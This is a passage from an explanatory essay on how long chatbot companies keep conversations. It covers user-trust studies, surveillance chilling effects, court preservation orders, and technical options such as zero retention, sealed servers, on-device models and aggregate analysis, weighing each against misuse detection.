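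The experiment also did not isolate the effect of memory, because a stranger differs from a companion in other ways. And the "stranger" did not really forget, because the researchers logged everyone's messages for debugging and word counts, although they did not read them. The participants' comfort therefore depended on what the chatbot told them, which they could not check.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked which privacy controls would make people more willing to confide in a chatbot. Their 354 American participants already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, and each rated four of nine controls. The options to delete a conversation or a whole account received the highest ratings, and anonymous chats were not significantly worse. Running the model on the user's own device rated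 lowest; its odds of a higher willingness rating were 0.25 times those for deleting a conversation.

That result does not mean that on-device processing put people off compared with having no control at all. Many participants did not understand it. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another, who understood it, worried that the chatbot would be less clever. The result is still awkward for engineers, because one of the strongest technical protections did the least to make people willing to confide. People preferred a delete button, which a court order had stopped from working for most ChatGPT users in 2025.

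About one in six participants thought no control would really protect them. One worried that being too honest about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". Kwesi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who had more control over their data sometimes took greater risks with it. A delete button that doesn't always work could leave users worse off if they reveal more because of it.

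Users who become more cautious can still get help from a chatbot. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that a privacy panel had made them think more about what they typed. One had started removing or faking private details in emails before asking ChatGPT to work on them, and so still got help while exposing less. Someone who decides not to ask at all is worse off, because they get no help.

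The best causal evidence comes from internet use in general. Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. Every three days, each participant read a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. A random 70% of the time, the material also discussed data surveillance. For example, one ordinary article was about new abortion bans in the United States, and the surveillance version was about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

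After reading about surveillance, the same people felt less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for information about it (odds ratio 0.87) and to disclose something personal (odds ratio 0.77). If half of them would normally have searched, about 47% would do so after reading. These are small effects from a single article. People who had seen more of the surveillance material over the six weeks were not consistently more inhibited than those who had seen less, so the study does not show that the effect builds up. The articles may also have made the subjects themselves seem more dangerous, which could inhibit people whether or not they felt watched.

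Promises of privacy may not stop people from censoring themselves when they are reminded of surveillance. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with about 5,000 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding people of government surveillance made them about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions, and assuring them of privacy made no difference. People in a democracy might trust such an assurance more.

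In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles then fell by 20%, according to a 2016 study by Jonathon Penney, described in the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Unlike most of the chatbot research, Penney's study measured what people actually read.

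No published study appears to have compared what people typed into a chatbot before and after they learned that courts could obtain it. ChatGPT grew from more than 400 million weekly users in 2025 to more than 900 million in 2026 despite the publicity about court orders, but total use is weak evidence of whether people changed what they typed. The evidence supports a modest chilling effect on sensitive subjects, which could grow as more people learn of legal demands.

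### A month or five years

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more data is at risk. If a user starts *c* conversations a day and the company deletes each one after *T* days, it will eventually hold a steady *c* × *T* of that user's conversations. One breach or unexpected demand could expose them all.

The benefit for detecting misuse grows differently. If an attacker spreads requests evenly over *D* days and logs are kept for *T* days, investigators on the last day can see a share *T*/*D* of the attack, up to 100%. The table assumes that an ordinary user has five conversations a day.

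| Company keeps chats for | Ordinary user's chats at risk | Visible share of a 10-day attack | Visible share of a 60-day attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 | 30% | 5% |
| 30 days | 150 | 100% | 50% |
| 18 months | 2,740 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 9,130 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping chats for five years instead of 30 days exposes about 60 times as many of an ordinary user's chats. Investigators would see no more of the shorter attack and twice as much of the longer one. So spotting misuse is a good reason for a company to keep everyone's chats for weeks, but a poor reason to keep them for years.

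The calculation leaves out harms that nobody notices until much later. The Tumbler Ridge families needed chats from eight months before the attack. A company can cover some of those cases by keeping flagged conversations longer and deleting the rest, but it will then lose the evidence in cases its systems miss, such as the shooter's second account. It can also let users save their own histories for longer, which would have been enough for Adam Raine's parents.

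### Can a court demand data that nobody kept?

Google provides the best-known test of the claim that a company cannot hand over data it does not have. In December 2023 it announced that it would move Location History, the data at issue in *Chatrie*, from its servers to users' phones. Users can still back up the data to Google's servers, but the backups are encrypted so that Google cannot read them. The company also cut the default storage period from 18 months to three.

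Once the records were stored on separate phones, Google could no longer search everyone's at once, and by 2025 it had stopped answering geofence warrants for Location History. This design change ended the practice at Google before the Supreme Court had ruled on it.

Police who already have a suspect can still get a warrant for that person's phone. They can also ask mobile networks which phones connected to a particular tower, or turn to other apps that collect locations. But if they had no suspect, as in the Virginia credit union robbery, they could not find the robber today the way they found Okello Chatrie.

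Chatbot companies cannot copy Google's solution exactly. A phone can record its own movements without Google's servers, but the most capable AI models run in data centres, which have to receive a prompt to answer it. The company can choose not to keep the prompt, but a court may be able to order it to do so.

In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a case in a California court, film studios sued TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films, and wanted records of what its visitors had requested. TorrentSpy did not keep such logs. A magistrate judge reasoned that the information existed briefly in the server's working memory, and ordered the site to start recording it with visitors' network addresses masked. A district judge upheld the order, and TorrentSpy responded by blocking visitors from the United States.

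Proton, a Swiss encrypted email company, faced a similar demand in 2021. Swiss authorities ordered it to record the network address of a climate activist's account, which it did not normally log. Proton complied, but it could not provide the text of the activist's stored emails because it had no key to read them.

The May 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve chats from most of its users, but it did not cover business customers with zero data retention. No order can recover a chat that a company has completely erased. A court can, however, order a company to change a setting and start keeping future chats, so those are safe only if the company is unable to record them. Forcing a company to redesign its product is a much larger demand. In 2016 the US government obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a mass shooter's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI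 found another way into the phone before the courts settled whether they could require this.

### Ways to keep less

Companies have several technical options, and each gives up some ability to detect or investigate misuse.

| Option | Who can read a prompt during processing | What the company could still hand over | Safety check it weakens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short deletion window | The company | Chats inside the window | Spotting misuse spread over a long period |
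| Zero data retention | The company | Account records and any flagged material | Comparing one customer's requests over time |
| Encrypted storage | The company | Account records and unreadable chats | Rereading old chats after a complaint |
| Sealed hardware | Nobody, if the seal holds | Account records | Human review and reports to police |
| Model on the user's device | Nobody but the user | Little or nothing | All monitoring and bans by the company |
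| Aggregate analysis, then deletion | The company | Summaries and statistics | Checking what one person wrote |

A short deletion window is the simplest approach. The company automatically deletes each chat after a set period, though backup copies may take longer to disappear. Police can pause deletion for a known account with a 90-day preservation request, so the window mainly protects people against demands that arrive after the chats have been deleted.

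With zero data retention, the server holds the prompt in memory while it writes the answer, then discards both. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, but they cannot connect it to earlier requests unless the system keeps a score or summary of them.

### Encrypted chats and sealed servers

Some chatbots, such as Proton's Lumo, store conversations in a form that the company cannot read. The user's app encrypts the prompt and sends it to Proton's server, which decrypts it so that the model can answer. The system then encrypts the saved conversation with a key that only the user controls. If police demand the history, Proton can give them only encrypted text. But the server must decrypt each new prompt, so a court could try to make Proton copy prompts then, much as the Swiss authorities made it log an address.

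Sealed hardware tries to close that gap. Apple uses a system called Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The details differ, but both work roughly like this:

1. The user's phone asks the server to prove what software it is running. The server's chip replies with a signed fingerprint of that software.
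2. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public record of approved versions, and refuses to send anything if they do not match.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the approved server can read it, and sends it through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's network address.
4. The server decrypts the prompt in protected memory, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and erases its copies.

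Outside researchers can inspect the approved software. If a court ordered Apple to add a recording function, Apple would have to list the new version publicly before phones would accept it, so the change would be hard to keep secret.

The protection depends on the hardware. Meta relies on protected modes in AMD and Nvidia chips, while Apple built its servers around its own chips. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from protected modes on recent Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access to the machine, which a company has if it runs its own data centre. Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion rightly said that the protection these technologies offer also depends on how companies implement them. The AI's answer also remains on the user's phone, where police with a warrant may find it.

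Sealed hardware makes it much harder for a company to act on a threat. A program running on the hardware can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. But if it flags a user who seems to be planning a shooting, no employee can read the conversation to see whether it is fiction, and the relay may prevent the company from linking the flag to an account. With this hardware, staff could not have debated the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is a compromise that reports a problem's category and severity. Those reports may be enough to restrict an account, but they are weak evidence for sending police to someone's home.

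### Leaving the company out

People can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computers. Their prompts then stay on the computer unless the model uses an online tool such as a search engine. No chatbot company receives anything that it could disclose or that a court could order it to keep.

A user who runs a model on their own laptop gives up some quality, since a laptop cannot run the largest models, and has to protect the computer. Police can seize it, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the saved chats from the user. The public also loses some protection, because no company can ban a dangerous user, warn anyone or notice that hundreds of people are attempting the same fraud.

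### Keeping the patterns and discarding the chats

Much of what companies want to learn is about groups of users. Anthropic's Clio system, which Tran and colleagues mention as a way of studying chats indirectly, has one AI model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. The system drops groups with too few people, so staff see broad patterns instead of one person's unusual problem.

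A company could run an analysis like Clio's while the chats are a few weeks old, keep the results and erase the text, though Clio does not require Anthropic to delete anything. The company would still know how many people ask about rent disputes, and it could notice a sudden rise in requests for phishing emails. But it could not answer a question that nobody had thought to ask before the chats were erased.

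Summaries would also be poor evidence against the company that wrote them. The news publishers needed ChatGPT's exact words to show copying, and they did not trust OpenAI's labels. A company could partly meet that objection by keeping a small random sample of full conversations from users who had agreed, so outsiders could check the summaries for accuracy.
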